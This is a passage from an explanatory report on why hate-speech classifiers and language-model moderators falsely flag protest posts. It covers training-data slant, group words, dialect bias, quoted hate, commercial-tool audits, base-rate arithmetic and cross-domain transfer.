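| Tweet, paraphrased | Annotators' label | Left-trained | Neutral | Right-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the people could elect the chancellor directly, Merkel would have been history long ago | Not offensive | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
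| Of course the do-gooders all say yes, because they know it won't happen | Offensive | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

The last three columns show each classifier's estimate of the probability that the tweet is offensive. The left-trained classifier was almost certain that an ordinary complaint about Angela Merkel was offensive. The German word for "chancellor" appeared in none of its harmless training tweets, so the classifier associated the word with offence, and Merkel's name raised the score further. The right-trained classifier underestimated the probability that a tweet containing "Gutmenschen" (do-gooders), a favourite taunt of the German right, was offensive. The word appeared in many of the tweets it was trained to treat as harmless.

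The F1 scores are weaker evidence than they look. Each classifier was tested on harmless tweets from its own camp, so the three scores are not directly comparable. Wich and colleagues acknowledge that much of the offensive material may have come from the right, which would make it harder to distinguish from ordinary right-wing tweets. They also assumed that every tweet from the two networks was harmless, reasoning that members would have reported any hate speech. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) finds this assumption unconvincing. Some of the tweets were surely offensive, and labelling them harmless would have trained the classifiers to accept insults from their own side. The Merkel tweet is only one case, but it shows how a false positive arises.

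The protest datasets may have a milder version of the same problem. Supporters' tweets far outnumber opponents' in MeTooMA and ClimaConvo, so most of the non-hateful examples probably come from supporters. A classifier trained on these datasets therefore has relatively few non-hateful tweets by opponents to learn from. This should lead to more false positives on opponents' tweets, although nobody has tested this on these datasets.

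Wich and colleagues recommend collecting training tweets from a politically balanced set of sources. They also suggest letting users choose among openly partisan filters. All would block obvious hate, but each would judge borderline posts by one group's norms. They test neither idea in their paper, and the second would leave no common rule for the posts that people argue about most.

A slant can also come from the text used to pretrain a language model, before it is trained to detect hate. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) compares left-leaning and right-leaning models on the same posts. The two right-leaning models flagged a post jeering at a "Typical White Guy Rule", which the two left-leaning models missed. The result was reversed for a post that used a slur for a Muslim and complained about being banned from Facebook. Annotators had labelled both posts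 hateful, so these are cases of missed hate, not false alarms. They still suggest that the choice of model can affect whose angry posts get flagged.

### Words that name a group

If the word "Black" is more common in hateful training posts than in harmless ones, writing out "Black Lives Matter" can raise a post's hate-speech score.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this problem in a toxicity classifier that gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, then

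P(toxic | "gay") = 0.096 × 0.03 / 0.005 = 0.58

More than half of the Wikipedia comments containing "gay" were toxic, so the classifier could do well by treating the word as toxic. The share was 19% for "muslim" and only 11% for "black", barely above the average for all comments. Wikipedia editors used "gay" to insult each other, but "black" would be a much stronger sign of hate in posts from a white supremacist forum. The risk to a protest post therefore depends on where the training data came from.

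As a remedy, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen so that the share of toxic text among examples containing each affected word was about the same as in the whole dataset. They also matched the passages by length, because short comments were more often toxic. Then they tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences, such as "I am a [group] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [group]", with different group words in the gap.

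To measure the bias, they calculated the false-positive rate for all the sentences (FPR) and for those containing each word t (FPR_t), and added up the differences:

Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

The sum is zero if the classifier makes false alarms equally often for every word. It fell by 29% with the chosen passages and rose by 5% with the same number of random passages. The classifier remained just as good at ranking toxic comments above harmless ones. The remedy takes little effort, but it works only for words that someone has thought to check, and the language of an encyclopaedia article about homosexuality is not much like that of a placard at a Pride march.

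Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, changed the training procedure instead of the data. Their main dataset came from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. They trained a BERT model on 24,353 posts, of which 2,027 were hateful, and tested it on 12,500 New York Times articles containing words such as "muslim" and "black". The model flagged 22% of the articles, which they assumed contained no hate speech except in quotations. One flagged sentence from the newspaper reported that many Africans most feared ethnic hatred of "black against black".

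Their correction has three steps:

1. Measure how much the model relies on a group word. Hide the word, see how far the hate score drops, and repeat this with different surrounding words. The average drop is the word's importance, φ.
2. Add a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise. If the ordinary error is L′, the new total is L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)², where the sum covers the group words in the post and α sets the strength of the penalty.
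3. Train the model as usual. To keep the total low, it has to stop treating the group words as hateful in themselves and use the rest of the sentence.

The researchers compared this with simply deleting 25 group words from every post:

| Method | F1 for hate on Gab | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Delete the group words | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 69.5 | 16.8% |
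| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 66.7 | 9.9% |

Deletion halved false positives but also made the model miss more hate. Recall fell from 67% to 60%, since deletion turns "Black people are animals" into "people are animals". The strong penalty also halved false positives, but recall was 69%. The penalty applies to a word's average effect, so the model can still react to "Black" and "animals" together. The F1 differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they do not show that the weak penalty improved hate detection. On a second dataset, from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, the uncorrected model wrongly flagged only 8% of the articles, and the strong penalty reduced this to 5%.

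A team studying a protest could apply the same method to words like "BLM", "Zionist" or "Greta Thunberg", and could find them as Kennedy and colleagues found their group words, by looking at which words a simple model relied on most. But the correction does not enable the model to reason. The researchers give the example of a post that reports Donald Trump's vulgar remark about Haiti, El Salvador and Africa, then adds that he was "simply speaking the truth". The second sentence makes the post hateful, but it contains neither a group word nor an insult.

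### African American English

A classifier can penalise a group's speech even if the post names no group. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, by Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), gives two examples from Perspective, Jigsaw's free scoring service. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English, 95%. It scored "What's up, bro!" at 7% and a similar greeting with the in-group form of the n-word at 90%.

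To find out how common the problem was, the researchers trained classifiers on two widely used Twitter datasets. The 2017 dataset from Davidson and colleagues separates hate speech from offensive language, and the other, from 2018, sorts about 100,000 tweets into four categories. The researchers used a language model to estimate from each tweet's vocabulary whether it was in African American English or "white-aligned" English, which is more common in white neighbourhoods. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly gave a tweet one of the harmful labels.

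| Training data | Wrong label | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 dataset | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2017 dataset | Hate speech | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 2018 dataset | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 2018 dataset | Hateful | 1.7% | 0.8% |

The dialect gap is very large for offensive and abusive language but small for hate speech, where its direction differs between the two datasets. This paper's strongest evidence concerns offensive and abusive language, although people often cite it as proof that hate-speech classifiers discriminate against Black users. The distinction disappears in practice if a platform or dataset groups offensive language with hate, as many do.

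The table may understate the problem in another respect. The researchers counted a flag as wrong only if the annotators had labeled the tweet differently, and the annotators may also have misjudged the dialect.

Thomas Davidson and two colleagues also found a racial bias in hate-speech datasets in 2019. According to Wich and colleagues, Davidson's team traced the bias to the overrepresentation of African American English in the abusive and hateful classes, while Sap's team traced it to annotators' insensitivity to the dialect. A dataset built by searching for slurs could have both problems, since the search brings in many tweets in which Black users address each other with a reclaimed word.

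Sap and colleagues tried to correct annotators' judgments by drawing their attention to dialect or race. Crowd workers rated 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another was also told the tweet's probable dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings when they saw only the tweet, 33.1% with the dialect information, and 30.1% with the race prompt. Only the race prompt significantly reduced how often workers found the tweets offensive themselves.

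This is good evidence that context changes labels, but it does not show that the new labels were more accurate. Three quarters of the workers who gave their race were white, and some may have softened their ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment also did not include training a classifier on the new labels. The method would be easy to try on a dataset of tweets about Black Lives Matter, and a team could check the results by asking speakers of the dialect to rate the same tweets.

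More recent work suggests that models trained on the old data still have this problem. For a master's thesis, *Language, Identity, and Bias*, Dees (2025) used a small BERT variant trained on the 2017 dataset to classify 1.1 million tweets from 2013 that were probably in African American English. Dees then read 500 of the tweets the model had labeled hateful and judged 22% of them to be hateful. Most of the rest were offensive, but about a third of the 500 were neither. One said only that some young men were out there hungry, and used the n-word for them.

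The labels are one person's judgement. The thesis also lacks a matching sample in white-aligned English, so it cannot show how much of the error is due to dialect. Any classifier for rare content will produce many false positives. The role of a single word is clearer, since some form of the n-word appeared in 38% of the wrong predictions that Dees examined.

### Quotation and testimony

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. The racist at the march uses the sentence "Black people are animals" to insult people. The parent who reports it on social media only mentions it. A classifier that adds up suspicious words cannot tell the difference, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a logistic regression has learned these weights:

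| | Parent's post | Racist's post |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| "Black" | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| "animals" | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| "yelled" and "shame" | +0.7 | 0 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability of hate | 0.69 | 0.52 |

The parent's post scores higher because it contains everything the racist said plus the parent's anger about it. At a threshold of 0.6, the system would flag the parent's post but not the racist's. A model like BERT can take account of the quotation marks and the words around them, but it will learn what they mean only if its training data contains enough quoted hate that annotators have labelled harmless.

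An overall test score is a poor measure of this ability, because few posts in a typical test set quote hate. HateCheck, a collection of test posts that Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, tests one function at a time, such as whether a classifier can handle counter-speech, negated hate ("no Muslim deserves to die") or reclaimed slurs. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that research models had trouble with all three on HateCheck, and that Perspective did better but still had significant difficulties. It also reviews a later study of antisemitism, which found that Perspective often misclassified legitimate counter-speech as hateful.

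Testimony is at even greater risk of being mistaken for hate. Someone who describes being abused by a police officer at a march may need to repeat a slur, name her own race and swear, all of which can raise a classifier's hate score. Writing in African American English can raise it too. The training data may make this worse. In the MeTooMA dataset, for example, annotators gave a hate label to what reads like a man's account of being sexually assaulted.

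The corrections described so far do little to keep such posts from being misclassified. Reducing the importance of "Black" does not help if the model flags a post because of "are animals", and adding harmless encyclopaedia articles does not train it to distinguish quoted abuse from abuse. A more direct approach would be to add counter-speech and testimony to the training data, labelled by people who have read the whole post.

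### What newer audits find

Many websites use a commercial tool instead of building their own classifier. They send it each comment, and it returns a score that they use to decide what to do with the comment. Hartmann and colleagues tested five of these tools between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries. The table gives their results for two of the four datasets they used: Civil Comments, which contains fairly long online comments, and HateXplain, which contains short posts from Twitter and Gab. Half of the posts in each test were hateful or toxic.

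| Tool | Civil Comments: harmless posts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful posts missed | HateXplain: harmless posts flagged | HateXplain: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 76.8% | 4.0% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
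| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 42.3% | 20.6% |

On HateXplain, every tool flagged at least 40% of the harmless posts. These posts resemble protest tweets in length and tone, but the false-positive rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary stream of protest posts. HateXplain's posts were found by searching for lists of suspicious words, as Dees explains, so even the harmless ones tend to contain a word that could trigger a flag. Perspective's false-positive rate was 3% on one dataset and 42% on the other, so a commercial tool's performance on one dataset does not reliably predict its performance on new material either.

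Classifiers still mistook mentions of minority groups for hate. On a dataset of mostly machine-written statements about minorities, Google's tool flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The researchers also took harmless sentences and replaced the name of a minority with that of the corresponding majority. "Gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was fairly small for words referring to Black people and women, and words for Latin American people often scored lower than "white". OpenAI's tool was the least biased overall. The differences between groups suggest that posts about a Pride march are at greater risk of this error than posts about a Black Lives Matter march, although the audit did not select posts about either.

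To find out what had gone wrong, two of the researchers read 928 false positives from HateXplain and the machine-written dataset. They used a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a tool's score, and assigned each error to a cause. The main ones were:

| Cause | Share of a tool's false positives |
|---|---|
| Descriptive statement | 9–35% |
| Neutral sentence that names a group | 6–27% |
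| Slur in a post that is not hateful | 5–23% |
| Counter-speech | 6–9% |
| Reclaimed word | 0–10% |
| Target that is not a protected group | 2–9% |
| Dialect | 1–7% |

Across the five tools, the researchers could not settle on a cause or a verdict for another 9% to 17% of the posts. They thought 2% to 13% were hateful, meaning that the tool was right and the dataset's label was wrong. They agreed with each other moderately well, with a kappa of 0.61.

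Each cause's share of the errors depends on what was in the datasets. Counter-speech accounts for 6% to 9% of the errors, but if few posts in the data quoted hate, the tools could have flagged nearly all of them. Attacks on unprotected targets, which include most harsh political opinion, are also a minor cause in these datasets, but they would probably be a major one in a stream of tweets about the police, a government or a protest movement.

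Because the tools relied on group words, they also missed hate. Posts that insulted a minority through a stereotype or a coded expression, without naming the group or using a slur, often contained nothing the tools could detect. On a dataset with many such posts by real users, the five tools missed between 22% and 55% of the hateful posts. An opponent of a march who writes plainly about Black people is thus more likely to be flagged than one who expresses contempt for them in coded language.

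Customers can fix some of these errors by changing the threshold at which a post is flagged. The tools were often better at ranking posts than at separating them at the chosen threshold, which suggests that a different threshold would have worked better. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that the companies give customers more guidance on setting one. But in the invented example, no threshold would flag the racist post without also flagging the parent's, because the parent's post scored higher.

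## False alarms, base rates and test scores

Papers on hate-speech detection usually report accuracy, precision, recall and F1, but not how many harmless posts the classifier flagged. Readers can often calculate that number from the published figures. It tends to look worse than the headline score, and worse still on a real platform, where hate is much rarer than in the test set.

### Working back from a leaderboard

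The 2024 competition on climate activism suits this exercise because Thapa and colleagues published the make-up of the test set and four scores for every entry. (Their abstract attributes the winning hate-detection score to the stance task, so the figures here come from the leaderboard.) Annotators labelled 188 of the 1,562 test tweets hateful and the other 1,374 not hateful.

A team called CUET_Binary_Hackers won with a multilingual version of BERT. Its accuracy was 96.35% and its macro recall 91.73%. Macro recall is the average of two shares: the hateful tweets that the system caught and the other tweets that it correctly left alone. Call the number of missed hateful tweets m and the number of false alarms f. Accuracy fixes their sum:

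m + f = 1,562 × (1 − 0.9635) = 57

Macro recall fixes how the 57 errors divide between the two classes:

m/188 + f/1,374 = 2 × (1 − 0.9173) = 0.1654

The only whole numbers that fit are m = 27 and f = 30. The system therefore flagged 191 tweets, of which 161 were hateful and 30 (16%) were not. These counts also match the team's macro precision and macro F1 to two decimal places, so the reconstruction is reliable.

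The winning system had a macro F1 of 0.9144 even though one in six of its flags was wrong. Macro F1 averages the scores for the two classes, and the 0.98 for the non-hateful class, which is larger and easier to classify, raised the average above the 0.85 for the hateful class.

The same method works for the other entries:

| Entry | Rank | Macro F1 | Hateful tweets caught, of 188 | False alarms, of 1,374 | Share of flags that were wrong |
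|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUET_Binary_Hackers | 1 | 91.44 | 161 | 30 | 16% |
| AAST-NLP | 2 | 89.14 | 140 | 19 | 12% |
| Z-AGI Labs | 16 | 85.39 | 110 | 1 | 1% |
| Tanev's word list | 18 | 83.10 | 106 | 11 | 9% |
| A user called kriti7 | 20 | 80.26 | 177 | 162 | 48% |
| Empty_heads and pokemons | 21 | 46.80 | 0 | 0 | No flags |

The two teams in the last row have exactly the scores of a program that never flags anything, including an accuracy of 87.96%.

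The ranking depends little on false alarms. Z-AGI Labs came 16th with only one false alarm, and Tanev's list of negative words, which came 18th, produced about a third as many as the winner. Both ranked low because they missed more than 40% of the hateful tweets. The entry by kriti7 caught more hate than the winner, but the annotators considered nearly half of the tweets it flagged harmless. Anyone who chooses a classifier from the top of this table accepts the organisers' trade-off between false alarms and missed hate, probably without noticing.

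### From the test set to a platform

Hateful tweets made up 12% of the test set. To see what happens at other base rates, let b be the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate. Out of all posts, a share b is hateful and the classifier catches R of it, which makes bR correct flags. The remaining share, 1 − b, is harmless and the classifier flags F of it, which makes (1 − b)F false alarms. So

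precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

The competition's winning system flagged 161 of the 188 hateful posts in the test (R = 0.856) and wrongly flagged 30 of the 1,374 other posts (F = 0.022). Hateful posts made up 12% of the test set (b = 0.12). With these values, the formula gives a precision of 84%, the same as the system's precision in the test.

Now suppose that 1% of 100,000 posts are hateful. The system catches 856 of the 1,000 hateful posts but also flags about 2,160 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so only 28% of its flags are now correct. This share is lower because there are many more harmless posts to misclassify, even though the classifier recognises each kind of post as well as before.

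At a base rate of 1%, there are 99 harmless posts for every hateful one, so recall must be at least 99 times the false-positive rate for half the flags to be right. That ratio is 39 for the winning neural network and 70 for Tanev's word-counting system, which gives Tanev's system a precision of 42%. It is more precise than the winner, although it finds far less hate. Z-AGI Labs would have the highest precision, 89%, but that figure rests on one false alarm. With five, which could easily happen on another sample of tweets, its precision would be 62%.

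The winner's false-alarm rate is also subject to chance. Its 30 false alarms in 1,374 tweets are compatible with a true rate of about 1.5% to 3.1%, which would put its precision at a 1% base rate between 36% and 22%.

The calculation also assumes that R and F stay the same when the base rate changes. They might change in a general stream, where many of the extra harmless posts are about topics like football or breakfast that no classifier would flag. The true precision would then be higher than 28%. The assumption is more reasonable for posts under a protest hashtag, where the harmless posts are about as angry as those in the test set.

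### How rare hate speech is

The 1% in the example is on the high side for a large platform. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured base rates on the same 24 hours of Twitter as the 2026 study by Tonneau's team. Three annotators read each of 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% were hateful. In *NaijaHate* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), annotators read 30,000 random tweets by Nigerian users from a much longer period and found 49 hateful ones, or 0.16%. *NaijaHate* also reports that earlier estimates for large platforms ranged from 0.003% to 0.7%.

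The last column below shows the formula's results for these base rates, using the climate winner's R and F. These figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not forecast the performance of that system, which was trained only on English tweets about the climate.

| Sample | Hateful | Precision with the winner's error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Climate test set | 12% | 84% |
| India | 1.7% | 40% |
| German | 1.0% | 28% |
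| Average of the 12 HateDay samples | 0.7% | 22% |
| United States | 0.5% | 16% |
| English | 0.4% | 14% |
| Nigeria (NaijaHate) | 0.16% | 6% |

The base rates would be even lower under the platforms' rules, because HateDay counts attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate speech. Political targets account for 66% of the hate in the German sample, and without them the German rate would be about 0.3%. Twitter may have deleted some hateful tweets before collection, but this probably changed little because collection took place ten minutes after posting.

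Neither project measured the base rate among protest posts. It could well be higher than in a random sample, since people argue about race or religion more in protest posts than elsewhere. The climate data give only a wide range, from 12% under the annotators' loose guideline to 0.4% if only the 44 tweets aimed at communities are counted, though some of the tweets about individuals may also attack them for their race or sex. Most of the winner's flags would be right at a base rate of 12%, but about six in seven would be wrong at 0.4%.

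Tonneau and colleagues also tested existing classifiers on their random tweets. Average precision, which is roughly a classifier's precision averaged over all levels of recall, was 87.2% on HateCheck's purpose-written test posts, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

Much of that drop is again due to the low base rate. A program that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision about equal to the base rate, so when 0.7% of tweets are hateful, 9.4% is far better than guessing. But the classifiers also confused offensive tweets with hateful ones. About a third of the 50 tweets that the best classifier for each sample scored highest were offensive but not hateful. Offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones everywhere, by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. An opponent who swears at the marchers, or a marcher who swears at the police, is therefore more likely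 to be flagged by mistake than someone who complains politely.

### The Black Lives Matter scores

Kumar and Pranesh trained seven models on TweetBLM. The best was BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT, with an accuracy of 0.891, a precision of 0.934 and a recall of 0.850. Kumar and Pranesh do not report what share of the test tweets were hateful, but it can be calculated from these three scores.

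Let h be the hateful share of the test set. The misses are then 0.15h of all test tweets. The correct flags are 0.85h, and with a precision of 0.934 the false alarms come to 0.85h × (1/0.934 − 1), or 0.06h. Misses and false alarms together have to equal the error rate:

0.15h + 0.06h = 1 − 0.891

This gives h = 0.52, so about half of the test tweets must have been hateful, compared with 34% of the whole dataset. If 34% of the test tweets had been hateful, the same precision and recall would have produced an accuracy of 93%.

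Neither rounding nor chance can explain the gap. The test set was a fifth of the dataset, or about 1,830 tweets, and the share in a random sample of that size would be within two or three points of 34%. The other models' scores also imply shares well above 34%, about 51% or 52% for five models and 57% for the sixth. Averaging precision and recall over both classes, as in the climate competition, does not reconcile the scores with 34% either. Kumar and Pranesh may have balanced the test set without mentioning it, or calculated the scores in an unusual way.

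If about half of the test tweets were hateful, the false-positive rate was about 6.5%, three times that of the climate winner. If only 1% of tweets were hateful, precision would fall from 93% to about 12%, so roughly seven flags in eight would be wrong. These estimates are inferred from three published scores, and a table of the actual errors could prove them wrong. The scores may also be too high, because the researchers tuned their models' settings on the same fifth of the tweets they reported results on.

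### Wrong labels count as successes

Every number derived so far depends on the annotators' labels. If annotators wrongly labeled an activist's tweet hateful, as they arguably did with the one against the coal-fired power plant in Bangladesh, the scores count flagging it as correct and leaving it alone as a miss.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the full climate dataset, 151 of the 1,277 hateful tweets are aimed at organisations. At that rate, about 22 of the 188 hateful test tweets would be aimed at organisations, as would about 19 of the 161 that the winner correctly detected. If a stricter reader found no attack on a protected characteristic in any of these tweets, 49 of the winner's 191 flags would be wrong, or 26% instead of 16%, and its precision at a 1% base rate would fall from 28% to 20%.

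Tweets aimed at individuals are a much larger group, making up 63% of the hateful tweets. If half of these were also political criticism, like the tweet accusing Greta Thunberg of brainwashing teenagers, more than half of the winning system's flags would be wrong.

A system that followed the competition's definition perfectly would not flag the 22 tweets about organisations, and each would count as a miss. The winning system had 27 misses in total.

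Annotators can also miss real hate, in which case a classifier's correct flag is counted as a false alarm. This sometimes happened in the 2024 audit of commercial tools. But in the sample tweets from the protest datasets, most labelling errors mark political speech as hateful, so the recovered false-alarm counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

TweetBLM is the more worrying case because the examples of hate speech printed in the paper attack Black Lives Matter for its conduct or politics. A model could have achieved much of the 0.934 precision just by learning to recognise the movement's opponents.

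### From one movement to the next

A platform that wants to use a classifier during a new wave of protests cannot wait for thousands of labelled tweets about those protests, so it has to use a model trained on other data. The published scores are poor evidence of how well such a model will work. In the climate competition, the training and test tweets came from a random split of one collection. They shared hashtags, annotators and a year, and tweets from the same campaign probably ended up in both sets.

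An optimistic early result comes from Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*. They collected 20,000 English tweets on each of five topics (religion, gender, race, politics and sports), trained BERT on one topic at a time and tested it on all five. Their measure was the recovery ratio:

recovery = score on topic T after training on topic S / score on topic T after training on topic T

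The average was 96% in English and 92% in a matching Turkish dataset. If these figures are taken at face value, a model trained on tweets about race would lose little performance when applied to tweets about gender.

That reading is too generous, because the ratio is based on a weighted F1 over hateful, offensive and normal tweets, which counts each class in proportion to its size. Only 7% of the English tweets were hateful. Suppose a model had an F1 of 0.4 for hate and an overall score of 0.80. If its F1 for hate dropped to zero on a new topic and nothing else changed, the overall score would still be 0.77, a recovery of 96%. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a reader could not detect it from the English average. Toraman and colleagues also used the same guidelines and pool of annotators for every topic, so only the subject changed, whereas a new movement usually comes with a new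 definition of hate speech as well.

Other experiments found larger losses. *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (2022) reports that a classifier trained on hate against one identity group does poorly on hate against others, especially across the categories of race, religion and gender. A model trained on attacks on Black people during the Black Lives Matter protests would therefore be a doubtful choice for detecting attacks on women in posts about MeToo.

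Changing the dataset can lower a model's score a lot, even when the training data are broad. *PersonaHate* (2026) presents a method for generating synthetic training posts in the voices of many invented personas. One model trained on them had an F1 of 89.8% on a test set of machine-written posts and 70.9% on HateXplain's posts by real people. Changing the language can lower scores more. In *When Does Hate Transfer?* by Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026), a model trained on English scored 96 in English, 78 in French and 69 in German. There were exceptions, such as Persian, where models trained on Arabic or Indonesian did better than one trained on Persian. Girón and colleagues found that their checklist of ten questions lost less accuracy across datasets than fine-tuned models did, though it usually started from a lower score.

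A change in a model's F1 score does not show whether the model is raising more false alarms or missing more hate. *Hatevolution* (2025) measures the two separately over time. Between 2017 and 2022, most of the 20 language models it covers got worse at recognising hateful posts and better at recognising harmless ones. In paired sentences built to test newly coined words, six of the models changed their classification more than 10% of the time. Protest movements produce new slogans and nicknames quickly, so a model could miss new insults for months without any rise in false alarms.

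False alarms can also rise. *NaijaHate* found that a model trained on American data gave very high hate scores to a Hausa greeting meaning "how are you", because one of its words is spelled like an English slur for Jews.

None of these studies trains a classifier on one protest movement and tests it on another. *NaijaHate* comes closest. It tests a model trained on an older dataset of Nigerian tweets from the EndSARS protests against police brutality and the 2023 presidential election. The model's average precision was 70.5% on held-back tweets from that dataset and 1.9% on random Nigerian tweets. The low base rate of 0.16% explains only part of the drop, because the same language model reached 22.5% on the same random tweets when it was trained on about 4,000 tweets that the researchers had chosen for variety and their four Nigerian annotators had labelled.

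Both figures are uncertain because the random sample contains only 49 hateful tweets, but the gap between them is far larger than the margin of error. Some of the gap may reflect differences in labelling rather than topic, since the second model was trained and tested on labels from the same annotators. A platform that reused the protest-trained model on everyday Nigerian tweets would face differences in both topic and labelling, and could not have predicted the effect of either from the 70.5% figure.

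## Language models as judges of hate speech

A large language model can judge posts about a new protest before anyone has labelled any of them, because it works from a policy written in ordinary language. OpenAI proposed moderating posts this way in August 2023 (*ChatGPT can you solve the content moderation dilemma*, 2024), and Meta announced in March 2026 that it would move towards such models.

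### A policy in the prompt

Suppose a platform gives the model three rules:

1. Flag posts that attack people for their race, religion, sex or another protected characteristic.
2. Do not flag criticism or insults aimed at a movement, an institution or an occupation.
3. Do not flag posts that quote hate in order to report or condemn it.

The platform puts the post below the rules, then asks for a verdict, the rule that decided it and a short reason. For the post by the parent who quoted the man at the march, a good answer would be "not hateful" under rule 3, because the parent condemns the words. For the post by the opponent who called the marches a disgrace, a good answer would be "not hateful" under rule 2.

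The model writes this answer a piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the rules. No separate program checks whether the model has followed them. The model can cite rule 3 correctly and still apply it to a post that the rule does not cover.

The platform can also give the model the thread. Suppose a march organiser writes, "The printer misspelled the slogan on 400 placards," and a supporter replies, "Send them all back." The reply alone looks like a call to expel people, but after the organiser's post it clearly refers to the placards. The same reply under a photograph of Black marchers would be hate speech.

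A prompt like this could prevent several of the false alarms that older classifiers raise. It explicitly exempts quotation and political targets, and a change to the policy takes effect with the next post. The moderator who removed the Argentine poem saw only one of its eight images, whereas a prompt could include them all. Barakat and Jaf, two British computer scientists, write that language models interpret context better than traditional classifiers because they have learned from far more varied text.

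A language model would still make other mistakes. "White cops are terrorists" falls under both rule 1 and rule 2, and the model will produce a fluent reason for whichever verdict it reaches. A large model may have been trained on enough Farsi to treat "marg bar" as "down with", but it cannot account for a death last week unless someone includes the news in the prompt. And if the rule is bad, as Meta's ban on "death to" a head of state was, the model will apply it to everyone.

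Examples in the prompt can also mislead the model. If the platform illustrated its policy with tweets from TweetBLM, the prompt would include one that calls Black Lives Matter "a bunch of #terrorists" and is labelled as hate. That label contradicts rule 2, and the model might follow the example instead of the rule.

Irony is difficult for language models even with a good policy. A Black marcher might post a picnic photo with the caption "The animals have been fed" to mock racists without quoting or explicitly condemning them. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, report critical failures on irony and similar language in every model they tested.

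### The same text in seven systems

Two platforms that use different models could get opposite verdicts on the same post. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, measured how much seven systems differ. The systems were four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), the dedicated moderation services of OpenAI and Mistral, and Perspective.

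Each hateful test sentence starts with "all" or "some", names one of 125 groups, and adds one of about 55 hostile phrases. Most then end with one of 70 calls for hostility, exclusion or violence. These combinations produced 958,500 sentences, identical from group to group except for the name. About 380,000 more test sentences were neutral or friendly. The groups included races and religions, but also ideologies and interest groups such as animal rights activists.

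Average scores for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. These averages are hard to compare because one system's score is a confidence level, another's is a rating on a scale, and Perspective's measures toxicity. The table avoids this problem by comparing scores within each system for "woke people", a political target, and "Christians", a religious one.

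| System | "Woke people" | "Christians" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral moderation service | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Perspective | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI moderation service | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.40 |

All six systems gave higher scores when the target was religious, as the hate-speech rules of Meta, YouTube and X would require. But the difference was large only for OpenAI's moderation service, and there was almost none for Mistral's. Mistral's service flags a sentence when its score exceeds 0.629. The service's scores for sentences about woke people averaged 0.943, so at least 85% of those sentences must have been flagged.

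These are not necessarily false positives. Of the 7,668 hostile sentences about each group, only 108 lack a call to action, and many of the others would break a rule on violence regardless of the target. "These marches are a disgrace" is far milder than anything in the set, so the experiment is weak evidence about how the systems would treat it. By design, the prompts gave the general models no definition of hate speech, so the results show their default behavior. A platform that supplied rule 2 might get much lower scores for political targets.

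The scores varied most for interest groups, the kind of group that organises protests. The middle half of the scores for these groups spanned 0.56, compared with 0.25 for groups defined by sexual orientation. Girón and colleagues likewise conclude from earlier studies that prompted models do not share one stable notion of hate speech.

Fasching and Lelkes also asked the general models for a yes-or-no verdict and found the score at which each model's answer changed from no to yes. For Mistral Large, it was about 0.4 for woke people and Christians, about 0.5 for Asians, and above 0.6 for slurs against Black people. A sentence about woke people could count as hate at a lower score than one about Asians. The figure for slurs is less reliable because the model often refused to score sentences that contained them. A platform that used the verdicts would flag different posts from one that applied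 a single threshold to the scores.

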